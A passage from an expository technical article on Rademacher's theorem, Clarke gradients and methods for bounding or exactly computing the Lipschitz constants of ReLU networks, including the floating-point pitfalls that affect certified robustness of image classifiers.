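Because φ is smooth, D_v φ is the sum of its partial derivatives weighted by the entries of v. We substitute this sum on the right and then use the same identity along each axis to move the derivatives back to f. The result is

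∫ D_v f · φ dx = ∫ (v·∇f) · φ dx

The difference D_v f − v·∇f therefore integrates to zero against every test function. Hajłasz proves that such a function is zero almost everywhere. If it were at least ε > 0 on a closed, bounded set K of positive volume, we could choose a φ that equals 1 on K and drops to 0 just outside it. The integral would then be at least roughly ε times the volume of K, and so not zero. The same argument rules out negative values.

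So far the exceptional set depends on v. There are uncountably many directions, and a union of uncountably many null sets can fill the whole space. We therefore choose a countable list of directions v₁, v₂, … that comes arbitrarily close to every direction. A union of countably many null sets is still a null set, so at almost every point x the formula holds for every direction in the list.

We still need to cover the directions that are not on the list. If two directions differ by d, the slopes of f along them over a step of length h differ by at most Ld. The linear predictions v·∇f differ by at most √n·Ld, because each partial derivative is at most L in size. For any tolerance ε > 0, we pick finitely many listed directions such that every direction lies within ε/(2(√n + 1)L) of one of them. For short enough steps, the slope differs from the linear prediction by less than ε/2 in each of the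 picked directions, and therefore by less than ε in every direction. So f is differentiable at x.

If f is only locally Lipschitz, we apply the result on countably many balls that together cover the open set.

A function can be differentiable almost everywhere without being Lipschitz. By Stepanov's theorem, which both Heinonen and Hajłasz prove, a function is differentiable at almost every point where its slopes to nearby points stay bounded, even if the bound differs from point to point. For example, √|x| has a derivative everywhere except at 0, where it is infinitely steep, so no single Lipschitz constant works near 0.

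### From the gradient to the Lipschitz constant

A function that has a derivative almost everywhere may still change in ways its derivative doesn't capture. The standard example is the Cantor function on the interval from 0 to 1. It equals 1/2 on the middle third of the interval, and 1/4 and 3/4 on the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces. On the next four middle thirds it equals 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and so on. Continuity determines the remaining values.

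The flat stretches have a total length of 1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 + … = 1, so the derivative is 0 almost everywhere, yet the function rises continuously from 0 to 1. Anyone who measured its gradient at random points would find 0 each time and might wrongly conclude that the function is constant.

The Cantor function is not Lipschitz. After k steps of the construction, 2ᵏ pieces remain, each of length 1/3ᵏ, and the function rises by 1/2ᵏ across each. The average slope on these pieces is (3/2)ᵏ, which is already about 58 after ten steps. A Lipschitz function can't concentrate its rise like this, because its total change over a collection of intervals is at most L times their total length. For every Lipschitz function of one variable, the fundamental theorem of calculus holds:

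f(b) − f(a) = ∫ f′(t) dt, with the integral taken from a to b

Rademacher's theorem lets us recover the Lipschitz constant from the gradient. Let f be a Lipschitz score on an open set U that is convex, meaning that U contains the segment between any two of its points. We measure the gradient in the dual norm ‖∇f‖∗, the largest value of ∇f·u over all input changes u of size 1. This is the gradient's ordinary length if we measure input changes in l2, and the sum of the absolute values of its entries if we use l-infinity. The Lipschitz constant L of f on U equals the essential supremum of this norm, which is the smallest number M such that ‖∇f(x)‖∗ ≤ M at almost every x in U.

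To show that M ≤ L, let x be a point where f is differentiable, and choose u of size 1 such that ∇f(x)·u = ‖∇f(x)‖∗. The slope [f(x + tu) − f(x)]/t is at most L, and it approaches ‖∇f(x)‖∗ as t shrinks to 0. So the gradient's dual norm is at most L wherever the gradient exists.

For the reverse inequality, let x and y be any two points in U, and let Z be the set of points where f is not differentiable or the gradient's dual norm exceeds M. Z has measure zero, but in two or more dimensions so does the segment from x to y, which might lie entirely inside Z. For max(x₁, x₂), this happens whenever both points are on the diagonal.

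We avoid the problem by shifting the segment slightly, by a vector s. By Fubini's theorem, almost every line parallel to the segment meets Z in a set of length zero. We can therefore find shifts s as short as we like for which the shifted segment meets Z in length zero and still lies in U. On the shifted segment, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

f(y + s) − f(x + s) = ∫ ∇f(x + s + t(y − x))·(y − x) dt ≤ M‖y − x‖

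where t runs from 0 to 1. As s shrinks to 0, the left side tends to f(y) − f(x), because f is continuous. Exchanging x and y gives the same bound for f(x) − f(y), so L ≤ M.

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, state a version for functions with several outputs. It replaces the gradient with the Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the outputs, and under l2 the norm becomes the spectral norm. They state the result for every open set, but their proof uses the line segment from x to y, which may leave the set if it isn't convex. For example, suppose U consists of the intervals (0, 1) and (1.1, 2.1), and f is 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The gradient is 0 everywhere in U, but the Lipschitz constant of f is 10 because f changes by 1 across a gap of 0.1.

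For a ball, which is convex, the equality connects gradients to robustness. Because of it, Hein and Andriushchenko could use the largest gradient norm of a score gap in a ball as the gap's local Lipschitz constant. We can ignore every kink in the ball, and the argument also works for networks that aren't piecewise linear. But a bound on the gradient must hold almost everywhere in the ball, which a sample of gradients can't establish. Computing the true maximum for a trained network is hard.

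### How weak "almost everywhere" is

Although the exceptional set has no volume, it can contain every input that a computer can store. Let q₁, q₂, … be a list of all rational numbers, and define

f(x) = Σ 2⁻ᵏ (|x − q_k| − |q_k|), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The −|q_k| keeps each bracket at most |x| in size, so the sum always converges. People often leave out the −|q_k|, but then the sum can diverge if the list reaches large numbers too quickly. Subtracting a constant from each term doesn't change the slopes.

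The weights 2⁻ᵏ add up to 1, and each bracket is 1-Lipschitz, so f is 1-Lipschitz. At q₃, the third term has weight 1/8, and its slope jumps from −1/8 to 1/8. The other terms can't cancel this jump, because every term is convex and its slope can only increase from left to right. The slope of f therefore jumps by at least 1/4 at q₃. The same argument applies at every rational number, so f has no derivative at any of them.

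f has a derivative at every irrational number, and therefore at almost every real number, as Rademacher's theorem requires. But every floating-point number is rational, because it is a whole number multiplied by a power of two. So f is not differentiable at any number that a standard floating-point program can use as an input.

A distribution of real data can also lie entirely in a null set. When a grey photograph is saved in colour, each pixel has equal red, green and blue values, so these photographs form a null set in the 3,072-dimensional space of 32 × 32 colour images. The function that returns the larger of one pixel's red and green values is 1-Lipschitz, but it is not differentiable at any of these photographs.

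### The creases of a ReLU network

For ReLU networks, an elementary argument proves more than Rademacher's theorem does. A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ on-off patterns, and for each pattern the input to each unit is a fixed affine function of x. Unless that function is constant, it is zero only on a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the input space. All the points where a unit can switch on or off therefore lie on at most N·2ᴺ hyperplanes. Any other point has a small ball around it in which no unit switches, so the network is affine there and its gradient is constant.

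So the points where a ReLU network has no derivative lie in finitely many pieces of hyperplanes. They can't be scattered through every interval like the rational numbers, and no ReLU network computes the function f from the previous example. But a hyperplane may still contain actual inputs, such as the grey photographs.

The points where a unit's input is zero don't always form a thin set. In ReLU(ReLU(x)), the outer unit has input 0 for every x ≤ 0. The output is constant for x < 0, though, so only x = 0 lacks a derivative. Jordan and Dimakis call a network with n inputs "in general position" if each unit's zero set is a finite union of flat pieces of dimension n − 1, the common zeros of any two units have dimension n − 2, and so on. They prove that the networks that violate this condition form a null set in the space of weights. Because this result covers only almost all weights, it doesn't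 guarantee the condition for a particular network, especially one whose designer set some weights to exact values.

### The Clarke generalized gradient

At a point x where f has no gradient, we can still use the gradients at nearby points. When a sequence of points where f is differentiable approaches x, the gradients of f at those points may converge to a limit. The Clarke generalized gradient of f at x is the set of all weighted averages of such limits, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

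Rademacher's theorem ensures that this set is never empty for a locally Lipschitz function. Every ball around x has positive volume, so it contains points where f is differentiable. The gradients at these points are bounded near x, and every bounded sequence of vectors has a convergent subsequence.

ReLU has gradient 0 to the left of 0 and gradient 1 to the right. The Clarke generalized gradient at 0 is the set of all weighted averages of these two values, which is the interval [0, 1]. For max(x₁, x₂), the gradient is (1, 0) on one side of the diagonal and (0, 1) on the other, so the Clarke generalized gradient at a point on the diagonal consists of all vectors (λ, 1 − λ) with λ between 0 and 1.

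For g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the two kinks cancel and every gradient near 0 is 1, so the set contains only the number 1. The function p from earlier has gradients (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) near the origin. Its Clarke generalized gradient at the origin is the whole triangle with these corners, although both partial derivatives there are 0.

If a ReLU network is differentiable at a point, it is affine in a small ball around that point, so its Clarke generalized gradient there contains only the gradient. This isn't true of all Lipschitz functions. The function x²·sin(1/x), with value 0 at 0, has derivative 0 there, but its derivatives at nearby points oscillate between values close to −1 and 1, so its Clarke generalized gradient at 0 is [−1, 1].

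Jordan and Dimakis express the Lipschitz constant as the largest dual norm of the vectors in the Clarke generalized gradients over the region. On a convex region, this equals the essential supremum. If every gradient has a dual norm of at most M, so do the limits of those gradients and the averages of those limits, so including the kinks can't raise the value above M.

### Does every null set arise as an exceptional set?

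By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function can fail to be differentiable only on a null set. The converse, that for every null set some Lipschitz function is differentiable at no point of the set, holds for some values of the number of inputs n and the number of outputs m but not others.

For one input and one output, the answer is yes. *Full Non-Differentiability Sets of Typical Lipschitz Functions* (Merlo, 2019) credits Zahorski with showing that the sets that can occur are exactly the null sets that are countable unions of countable intersections of open sets. The set of rational numbers is one example, and every null set on the line is contained in a set of this kind.

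With several inputs and one output, the answer is no. David Preiss showed in 1990 that for n ≥ 2 there is a null set that contains a point of differentiability of every real-valued Lipschitz function. In the plane, we can build such a set from the lines through two different points with rational coordinates. There are only countably many of these lines, so we can enclose them in thin open strips whose total area within any bounded region is small. We repeat this with ever thinner strips and keep only the points that lie in the strips every time. The resulting set has area zero but still contains all the lines. Alberti and Marchese (2014), in *On the differentiability of Lipschitz functions with respect to measures in the Euclidean space*, conclude that Rademacher's theorem is not sharp, because some null sets are never contained in the set where a Lipschitz function is not differentiable.

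Preiss's set is dense, so it comes arbitrarily close to every point of the space. Doré and Maleva, in *A compact null set containing a differentiability point of every Lipschitz function* (2008), constructed a closed and bounded null set on which every real-valued Lipschitz function is still differentiable at some point. But they also point out that for every null set in the plane, there are two such functions that are never both differentiable at the same point of the set. Combining them gives a function with two outputs that has no derivative anywhere on the set.

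Preiss and Speight (2013), in *Differentiability of Lipschitz Functions in Lebesgue Null Sets*, settled the remaining cases with fewer outputs than inputs. They proved that for every n > 1, there is a null set in n-dimensional space such that every Lipschitz function with n − 1 outputs is differentiable at some point in the set. They look for a point where a slightly modified measure of the function's steepness along (n − 1)-dimensional planes is as large as possible. If the function weren't differentiable there, they could find a steeper point nearby, which would contradict the choice of point.

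Together with results by others, this means that the converse holds exactly when m ≥ n. Alberti, Csörnyei and Preiss proved that it holds in this case for n = 2. For larger n, Preiss and Speight relied on a result that Csörnyei and Jones had announced. An image classifier usually has far fewer scores (m) than pixel values (n), so the converse fails. With 3,072 inputs and ten scores, there is a null set in which every Lipschitz classifier is differentiable at one or more points. But only one point is guaranteed for each classifier, and it may not be an image of interest.

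Another converse concerns probability distributions instead of individual sets. Merlo reports that De Philippis and Rindler proved in 2016 that if every Lipschitz function is differentiable with probability one under a given distribution, then that distribution gives probability zero to every null set. So if a data distribution gives a null set positive probability, as in the simple case of the grey photographs, some Lipschitz function has a positive probability of not being differentiable at a point drawn from it.

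Alberti and Marchese showed that a weaker version of the theorem holds for such distributions. It guarantees differentiability only along certain directions, which depend on the distribution and the point. For the grey photographs, one such direction raises all three colour values of the chosen pixel equally. The larger of red and green then rises at the same rate, so it has a derivative in that direction even though it has no gradient.

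### Outputs in infinite-dimensional spaces

Rademacher's theorem assumes finitely many output dimensions, and it can fail completely without this assumption. For each x between 0 and 1, let F(x) be the function that equals 1 from 0 to x and 0 from x to 1. We measure the distance between two such functions by the area between their graphs. F(x) and F(y) differ by 1 on an interval of length |x − y|, so their distance is |x − y|, and F is 1-Lipschitz.

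But F has no derivative at any x. The difference quotient [F(x + h) − F(x)]/h is a spike of width h and height 1/h, with area 1. Halving h makes the spike half as wide and twice as high. The area between the old and new spikes is always 1, so the spikes don't converge to a function as h shrinks to 0.

The theorem extends to some infinite-dimensional outputs. *Exponential Stability and Initial Value Problems for Evolutionary Equations* (2017) proves it for functions of one real variable with values in a reflexive Banach space, a class that includes all Hilbert spaces. Cheeger and Kleiner describe a larger class of suitable spaces, those with the Radon–Nikodym property, in *Differentiating maps into L^1 and the geometry of BV functions*.

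Hajłasz proves a theorem by Bernd Kirchheim for functions whose outputs lie in an arbitrary metric space, where we can measure the distance between two outputs but can't subtract one from the other. By this theorem, a Lipschitz function has a well-defined speed in each direction at almost every input, meaning the distance its output moves per unit change in the input. The function F has speed 1 everywhere, although it has no derivative anywhere.

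## How can the Lipschitz constant of a trained network be found?

To certify a radius, we need a number L that is at least as large as the network's true Lipschitz constant. If L is twice the true constant, the certificate is still valid but covers only half the distance it could. If L is too small, the computed radius is larger than the proof allows, and an adversarial example may lie inside it. A method can therefore be used for certification if it returns the exact value or an upper bound, but not if it returns an estimate that could be too high or too low.

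### Multiplying the spectral norms

The upper bound on the l2 constant that takes the least computation is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet. The bound holds because, if one function stretches distances by at most a factor of K and the next by at most a factor of M, applying one after the other stretches distances by at most a factor of KM.

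The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. The network g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has the column (1, −1) as its first weight matrix and the row (1, −1) as its second. Each has spectral norm √2, so the product is 2, although g(x) = x and the true constant is 1. The product is too large because it allows for both hidden units being active at once, which never happens. A network made of ten copies of g in sequence still returns its input unchanged, but its product is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

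Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training*, trace this looseness to dead units (units that always output 0), biases and badly scaled weights. For example, let y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, z is always 0. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, but the product of the two layers' constants is one million.

The product also does not depend on the biases, which determine when each unit switches on. Suppose 100 units each receive x plus a bias, and their output weights alternate between −1 and 1. Both weight matrices have spectral norm 10, so the product is 100. If the biases run from 1 to 100 in order, the units switch on one after another, their slopes cancel in pairs, and the true constant is 1. If the biases are 1 for the units with negative output weights and −1 for those with positive ones, only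 the 50 negative units are on between x = −1 and x = 1, and the true constant is 50. Both networks have the same weights, so any method that computes a valid upper bound from the weights alone must return at least 50 for each.

Finally, the product can differ between networks that compute the same function. For any positive number c, ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t), so we can divide a unit's incoming weights by 100 and multiply its outgoing weights by 100 without changing the function. Doing this to the first unit of g gives 100·ReLU(x/100) − ReLU(−x), which still equals x, but the product is now about 100. We can make the product as large as we like by choosing a larger factor.

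### Why the exact value is hard to compute

The l2 constant of a ReLU network's score is the length of its longest gradient. To find it, we have to know which units can be on together, and 60 units have about 10¹⁸ on-off patterns. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the l2 constant is NP-hard. No known algorithm computes it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

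Jordan and Dimakis proved that even roughly approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard under the l1 and l-infinity distances. Their result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. If it holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d raised to any fixed power below 1, such as d^0.99, where d is the length of the network's description. Their proof relates the constant to the size of the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them, which is equally hard to approximate.

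These theorems concern the worst networks of each size. They show that no fast method can guarantee a good bound for every network, but a fast method could still find good bounds for the networks people train.

### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives a tighter upper bound than the product because it considers all the layers together. The only fact it uses about ReLU is that the slope between any two points of its graph lies between 0 and 1. If a unit's input changes by v, its output therefore changes by some z between 0 and v, which we can write as

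z(v − z) ≥ 0

The network h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) shows how this helps. Its graph rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its true constant is 1, while the product of its spectral norms is again 2. Suppose x changes by v. Then the input of each unit changes by v, and their outputs change by some z₁ and z₂, so the output of h changes by z₁ − z₂. Expanding the brackets confirms that

v² − (z₁ − z₂)² = (v − z₁ − z₂)² + 2z₁(v − z₁) + 2z₂(v − z₂)

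The square can't be negative, and the slope condition ensures that the other two terms can't be either. So the output of h never changes by more than v, and the Lipschitz constant of h is at most 1.

LipSDP searches for such a proof automatically. It looks for the smallest L and nonnegative weights, here 2 and 2, such that L² times the squared input change, minus the squared output change, minus the weighted slope terms, is never negative. This expression is quadratic in the changes, so it is never negative exactly when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Minimizing L under this condition is a semidefinite program, which standard solvers can handle.

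For g, however, LipSDP can't return less than 2. It uses only the fact that ReLU's slopes lie between 0 and 1, so its bound must also hold for σ(t) = t, which meets the same condition. Replacing ReLU with this function turns g into x − (−x) = 2x, whose constant is 2. The bound also doesn't depend on the biases, so it must be at least 50 for both networks of 100 units.

The matrix has a row for every unit, so the program is slow to solve for a large network. ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani published in 2024, replaces the program with a sequence of smaller problems, one for each layer. A 2025 version gives bounds for a region around one input.

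### Exact computation for small networks

Jordan and Dimakis describe LipMIP, a method that computes the exact Lipschitz constant under the l1 or l-infinity norm for networks that output a single score. The local Lipschitz constant over a region of inputs equals the largest gradient norm in that region, and LipMIP turns the search for that maximum into a mixed-integer program. Such a program maximises a quantity under linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1.

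To see how a ReLU can become a set of linear inequalities, suppose that its input v lies between −5 and 5. We write z for its output and introduce a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ 5a, z ≤ v + 5(1 − a)

If a = 1, the inequalities force z = v, which is possible only if v is not negative. If a = 0, they force z = 0, which is possible only if v is not positive. So a indicates whether the unit is on. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by 1 at each unit that is on and by 0 at each unit that is off, and similar inequalities describe these multiplications. The solver tries values of the a variables and discards groups of on/off patterns once it has shown that none can give a larger gradient norm than the largest found so far.

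If we stop the solver early, its current upper bound is still valid. We can also let every a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier to solve. Jordan and Dimakis call this version LipLP, and it also gives an upper bound.

LipMIP is exact only for networks in general position, the condition from the previous section that almost all networks meet. The network g doesn't meet it, because both its units have input 0 at x = 0. At that point the inequalities allow a = 1 for both units, so the program computes a slope of 2 where the true slope is 1.

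Jordan and Dimakis tested LipMIP on a network with three hidden layers of 20 units each, trained to distinguish the digits 1 and 7. LipMIP took 69 seconds on average to find the exact constant in a small region, and the time varied by about as much from case to case. Jordan and Dimakis think it is unlikely to scale to large image classifiers, but they used its exact values to measure the errors of other methods.

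### Bounds for a region around one input

A certificate at radius ε only needs a constant that is valid within ε of the input, and many units can't switch inside such a small region. We can find some of these units by interval arithmetic. If every input value lies in a known range, simple rules give a range for the input of each unit in the first layer, then in the second, and so on.

In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues use these ranges to shrink the weight matrices. If a unit's input can't rise above 0 anywhere in the region, its output stays at 0. They delete that unit's row from the matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it, then multiply the spectral norms of the remaining matrices. Deleting rows or columns can't increase a spectral norm, so the result is never larger than the product for the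 full matrices.

Within a distance of 1 from x = 3, the second unit of g receives inputs between −4 and −2, so it is always off. After we delete it, both matrices contain only the number 1, and the local bound is 1. The same happens in each of the ten copies, so their combined bound falls from 1,024 to 1. Within a distance of 1 from x = 0.5, either unit can be on, so we can't delete anything and the combined bound remains 1,024.

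The local bound raised the certified robust accuracy of a network already trained with another method only from 51.3% to 51.8% on CIFAR-10, at an l2 distance of 36/255 (about 0.14). Huang and colleagues therefore also used the bound during training. They capped each ReLU's output, so that it is also constant for large inputs, and added a penalty that encourages constant outputs. A network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers trained this way reached 54.3%.

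On this new network, the global product certified only 51.0% of the test images. The local bound added 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.5 on the network trained without the local bound. Another 35.2% of the images were either misclassified without an attack or successfully attacked, so only the remaining 13.8% needed the slower local calculation.

We can also propagate ranges through the gradient computation. A unit that is certainly on multiplies the gradient by 1, one that is certainly off multiplies it by 0, and one that might switch multiplies it by something between 0 and 1. FastLip (Weng and colleagues, 2018) bounds each entry of the gradient this way. Shi and colleagues (2022) get tighter bounds by replacing the ranges with linear functions of the input, and can tighten them further by dividing the uncertain cases into smaller ones. Their method handles much larger networks than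 exact computation does.

### Estimates from sampled gradients

Computing the gradient at many random inputs and taking the largest gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the largest gradient in a sample can't exceed the largest overall. This value can't be used as L in a certificate, which requires an upper bound.

The function f(x) = ReLU(1000x) − ReLU(1000x − 1) is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 between 0 and 0.001, and stays at 1 afterwards. Suppose a classifier predicts one class if f(x) is above 0.5 and another if it is below. If we sample 1,000 random points between −1 and 1, there is a 61% chance that none lands on the steep stretch. Every gradient in the sample is then 0, and we would wrongly conclude that no change to x can alter a prediction, when a change of 0.3 is enough at x = 0.3. Gradient ascent may find steep points better than random sampling does, but, as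 Huang and colleagues point out, it still doesn't give a valid certificate.

The CLEVER score (Weng and colleagues, 2018) is meant to correct for the missing gradients using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. It draws many batches of points near an input and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. It then fits a distribution with a finite maximum to these norms and uses that maximum as an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. This can correct for a sample that is slightly too small, but a steep region that no sample has reached does not affect the recorded norms.

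Ian Goodfellow objected to CLEVER in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are nearly zero or otherwise uninformative even though small changes to the input can still make it misclassify, as with the flat networks in Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiment. CLEVER then underestimates the slope and therefore overestimates the safe distance. Goodfellow stressed that CLEVER only estimates a bound and doesn't prove one.

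"On Extensions of CLEVER: A Neural Network Robustness Evaluation Algorithm" replied the same year by extending the score to models that process their input through a step without a useful gradient. The extension substitutes a smoother function for that step when computing gradients. This removes one common cause of masking, but the score is still an estimate, so the extension doesn't answer Goodfellow's more general point.

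Jordan and Dimakis compared the results of several methods with the exact constant. They used the digit network described above, in regions where each pixel could change by up to 0.1, and networks with ten inputs trained on synthetic data, over the whole unit cube. A negative error means the method underestimated the constant.

| Method | What it returns | Time for digits | Error for digits | Error for synthetic data |
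|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | Lower bound | 0.33 s | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | Estimate | 20.6 s | −37% | +28% |
| LipMIP | Exact value | 69.2 s | 0% | 0% |
| LipLP | Upper bound | 0.23 s | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip | Upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | 20.6 s | +114% | +39% |
| Product of norms | Upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | +997% |

CLEVER returned 63% of the true constant for the digit network, so a radius based on that estimate would be about 59% too large. On the synthetic data it overestimated the constant, so multiplying the score by a fixed safety factor wouldn't reliably correct the error.

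Among the upper bounds, FastLip was closer to the true constant than LipSDP on the digits and much worse on the synthetic data, probably because FastLip benefits from small regions, where many units can be shown never to switch, while LipSDP doesn't use the region. LipSDP was also at a disadvantage because it bounds a global l2 constant, and the test concerned a local constant in another norm. Jordan and Dimakis found that the estimates became less accurate as training went on, so a method that works well on random networks may do worse on trained ones.

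### Training a network so that the product is nearly exact

Kuang and colleagues accept that the product of the spectral norms is useless for an arbitrary network, and train networks for which it is accurate. They add this product, multiplied by a small coefficient, to the training loss. Training then favours weights with a small product over others that fit the data equally well.

A network without activations shows why this can remove the slack. Suppose the first matrix multiplies one coordinate by 10, the second multiplies the same coordinate by 0.1, and both leave the other coordinate alone. Together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but their spectral norms are 10 and 1, which gives a product of 10. Kuang and colleagues prove that, for any chain of square matrices that returns its input unchanged, the product falls to the true constant of 1 exactly when each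 matrix stretches all directions equally. They have no such theorem for deep networks with activations and rely on experiments there.

They also replaced ReLU with the pair of functions cos(t) and sin(t). The squares of the two slopes always sum to 1, so the pair is never flat and can't produce dead units. The squared slopes of ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t) also sum to 1, except at t = 0. Treating the two units of g as one such pair lowers the bound from 2 to √2, and lowers the bound for ten copies of g from 1,024 to 32.

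To check how tight the product was as an upper bound, they searched for two inputs with the largest possible ratio of output change to input distance, starting from training images and keeping the best of 20 attempts. This ratio is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the true constant must lie between it and the product.

On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of width 128 had a product of 187 and a lower bound of 59 when trained without the penalty. With the penalty, the product was 5.69 and the lower bound 5.18, so the product overestimated the Lipschitz constant by at most 10%. The test error also fell slightly, from 1.70% to 1.41%. For comparison, Kuang and colleagues cite upper bounds between 50 and 500 that Fazlyab and colleagues obtained for MNIST networks of similar accuracy.

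The special activations were not essential. A penalised network with ordinary ReLUs had a product of 6.37 and a lower bound of 5.88, which is just as tight, although its test error was higher at 1.75%. The choice of norm mattered more. Penalising the product for l-infinity still left it at about 3.3 times the lower bound, compared with 120 times without the penalty. Part of the remaining gap may exist because the search missed a higher lower bound, not because the product is loose.

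Common penalties on the weights also lowered the constant, but didn't make the product equally tight. A penalty on the sum of all squared weights gave a product of 36 and a lower bound of 18. Since 36 is less than the unpenalised network's lower bound of 59, the true constant must have fallen. However, Jordan and Dimakis had computed exact constants on a small synthetic task and found that a penalty of this type raised the constant. The two experiments used different networks and norms, but given their conflicting results, such a penalty can't be relied on to reduce the constant, and it is safer to check each network.

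A nearly exact global constant still doesn't certify every robust prediction. At an l2 distance of 0.5 on normalised images, the product certified 68.4% of the test images for the penalised network, while the attack left 95.1% correctly classified. Most of this gap must come from other sources of looseness, such as using one global constant for every input, or from a weak attack, because the error in L is at most 10%. Kuang and colleagues tested only small networks on easy data, so it remains open whether the penalty works as well for large ones.

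### From the theorem to the program

All these bounds assume that we know the spectral norms, but power iteration, the usual algorithm for computing them, can underestimate them. The resulting bound may then be smaller than the true Lipschitz constant. Power iteration starts with a random vector u of length 1, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. The length of Wu is the estimate of the spectral norm. Since the spectral norm is the largest length that Wu can have, the estimate is never too large in exact arithmetic, but it is too small until u points in the direction that W stretches most.

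Suppose W doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its spectral norm is 2. If u starts in the direction (1, 10), the first four estimates are 1.01, 1.19, 1.78 and 1.98. In an eight-layer network, if the iteration stops when each layer's estimate is 5% too low, the product of the estimates is 34% too low and the certified radius is about 51% too large.

Huang and colleagues needed an average of 137 iterations for the norm estimate to converge for one layer of their CIFAR-10 network. To save time during training, they ran only two, starting from the vector saved for the same image in the previous round. When they started from random vectors instead, certified robust accuracy in the final evaluation was 0.5% with two iterations and 51.6% with ten. With too few iterations, training apparently makes the estimate small without making the true norm small.

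Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Multiplying the transpose of a matrix by the matrix squares the spectral norm, so after n such steps the 2ⁿ-th root of the Frobenius norm of the result is an upper bound on the original spectral norm. This holds for every n, so we can stop after any step. For the matrix above, the bounds are 2.236 before the first step, 2.031 after one step and 2.001 after two.

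In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) use Gram iteration in a certifier whose code they proved correct with the program verifier Dafny. The certifier represents numbers as exact fractions, so its own calculations have no rounding errors. While working on it, they found serious faults in a certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published in 2021.

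One fault affected networks with very small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next. This left the function essentially unchanged, but the faulty program computed a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. It reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 distance of 1.58. The researchers then found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set. The program also certified any input whose scores were all equal, at every distance, although such an input has no margin. Both faults were in the program, not in the theory of Lipschitz certificates.

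Even a correct certifier usually assumes that the network computes with real numbers, but actual networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. Jin and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker can exploit the resulting rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside a certified radius, including for linear classifiers, where the certified radius is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

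Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that a network running in floating point isn't a Lipschitz function. Rounding can move its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no finite multiple of their distance bounds the change. Murray found false certificates from the verified certifier on networks that store numbers in 32 bits, but at first only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice.

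He then tested ordinary images at the usual radii of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. For normally trained networks, the search found no false certificates. Their rounding errors are tiny, and most images pass the check by a wide margin. The search could have missed some cases, but the result suggests that rounding rarely causes false certificates for such networks.

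An attacker who controls the weights can use rounding error to produce false certificates. Murray added one million to the input of every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the next layer's biases to cancel the effect. Near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so adding one million to 0.53 and subtracting it again gives 0.5. In real arithmetic the change hardly affects the network, and the Lipschitz bound stays the same because it ignores biases. The altered network classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, almost as many as before, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. The same change produced at least 204 false certificates for Fashion-MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10.

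Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin. Let E₁ be a bound on the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E₂ a bound on that error anywhere within ε of it. The check certifies a prediction only if, for every rival class,

computed margin > L·ε + E₁ + E₂

where L is the Lipschitz constant of that score difference in real arithmetic. This check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. On the normally trained MNIST network it lowered the share of certified test images only from 95.74% to 95.50%, and on four other networks the loss was between 1.2 and 6.1 percentage points.

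On CIFAR-10, however, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%. The rounding bounds grow with the length of the input vector, which is about 207 times the certified distance in this case. The ratio is 35 for a network of the same architecture that lost only 1.2 points. Murray raised the share to 33.0%, recovering about half of the loss, by comparing each calculation with a more precise 64-bit run. The check certified nothing for networks that run in 16 bits.

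Exact fractions are also slow to compute with, and finding the spectral norm of the first CIFAR-10 layer this way took tens of hours. Murray instead ran Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and added a proven bound on the rounding error at each step, so the result remained an upper bound. This took 19.5 seconds for the entire network, and the bounds agreed with the exact ones to about ten digits. Murray checked the mathematics behind the method with a proof assistant, but not the Python program that carries it out.

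## How are networks built to have a small known Lipschitz constant?

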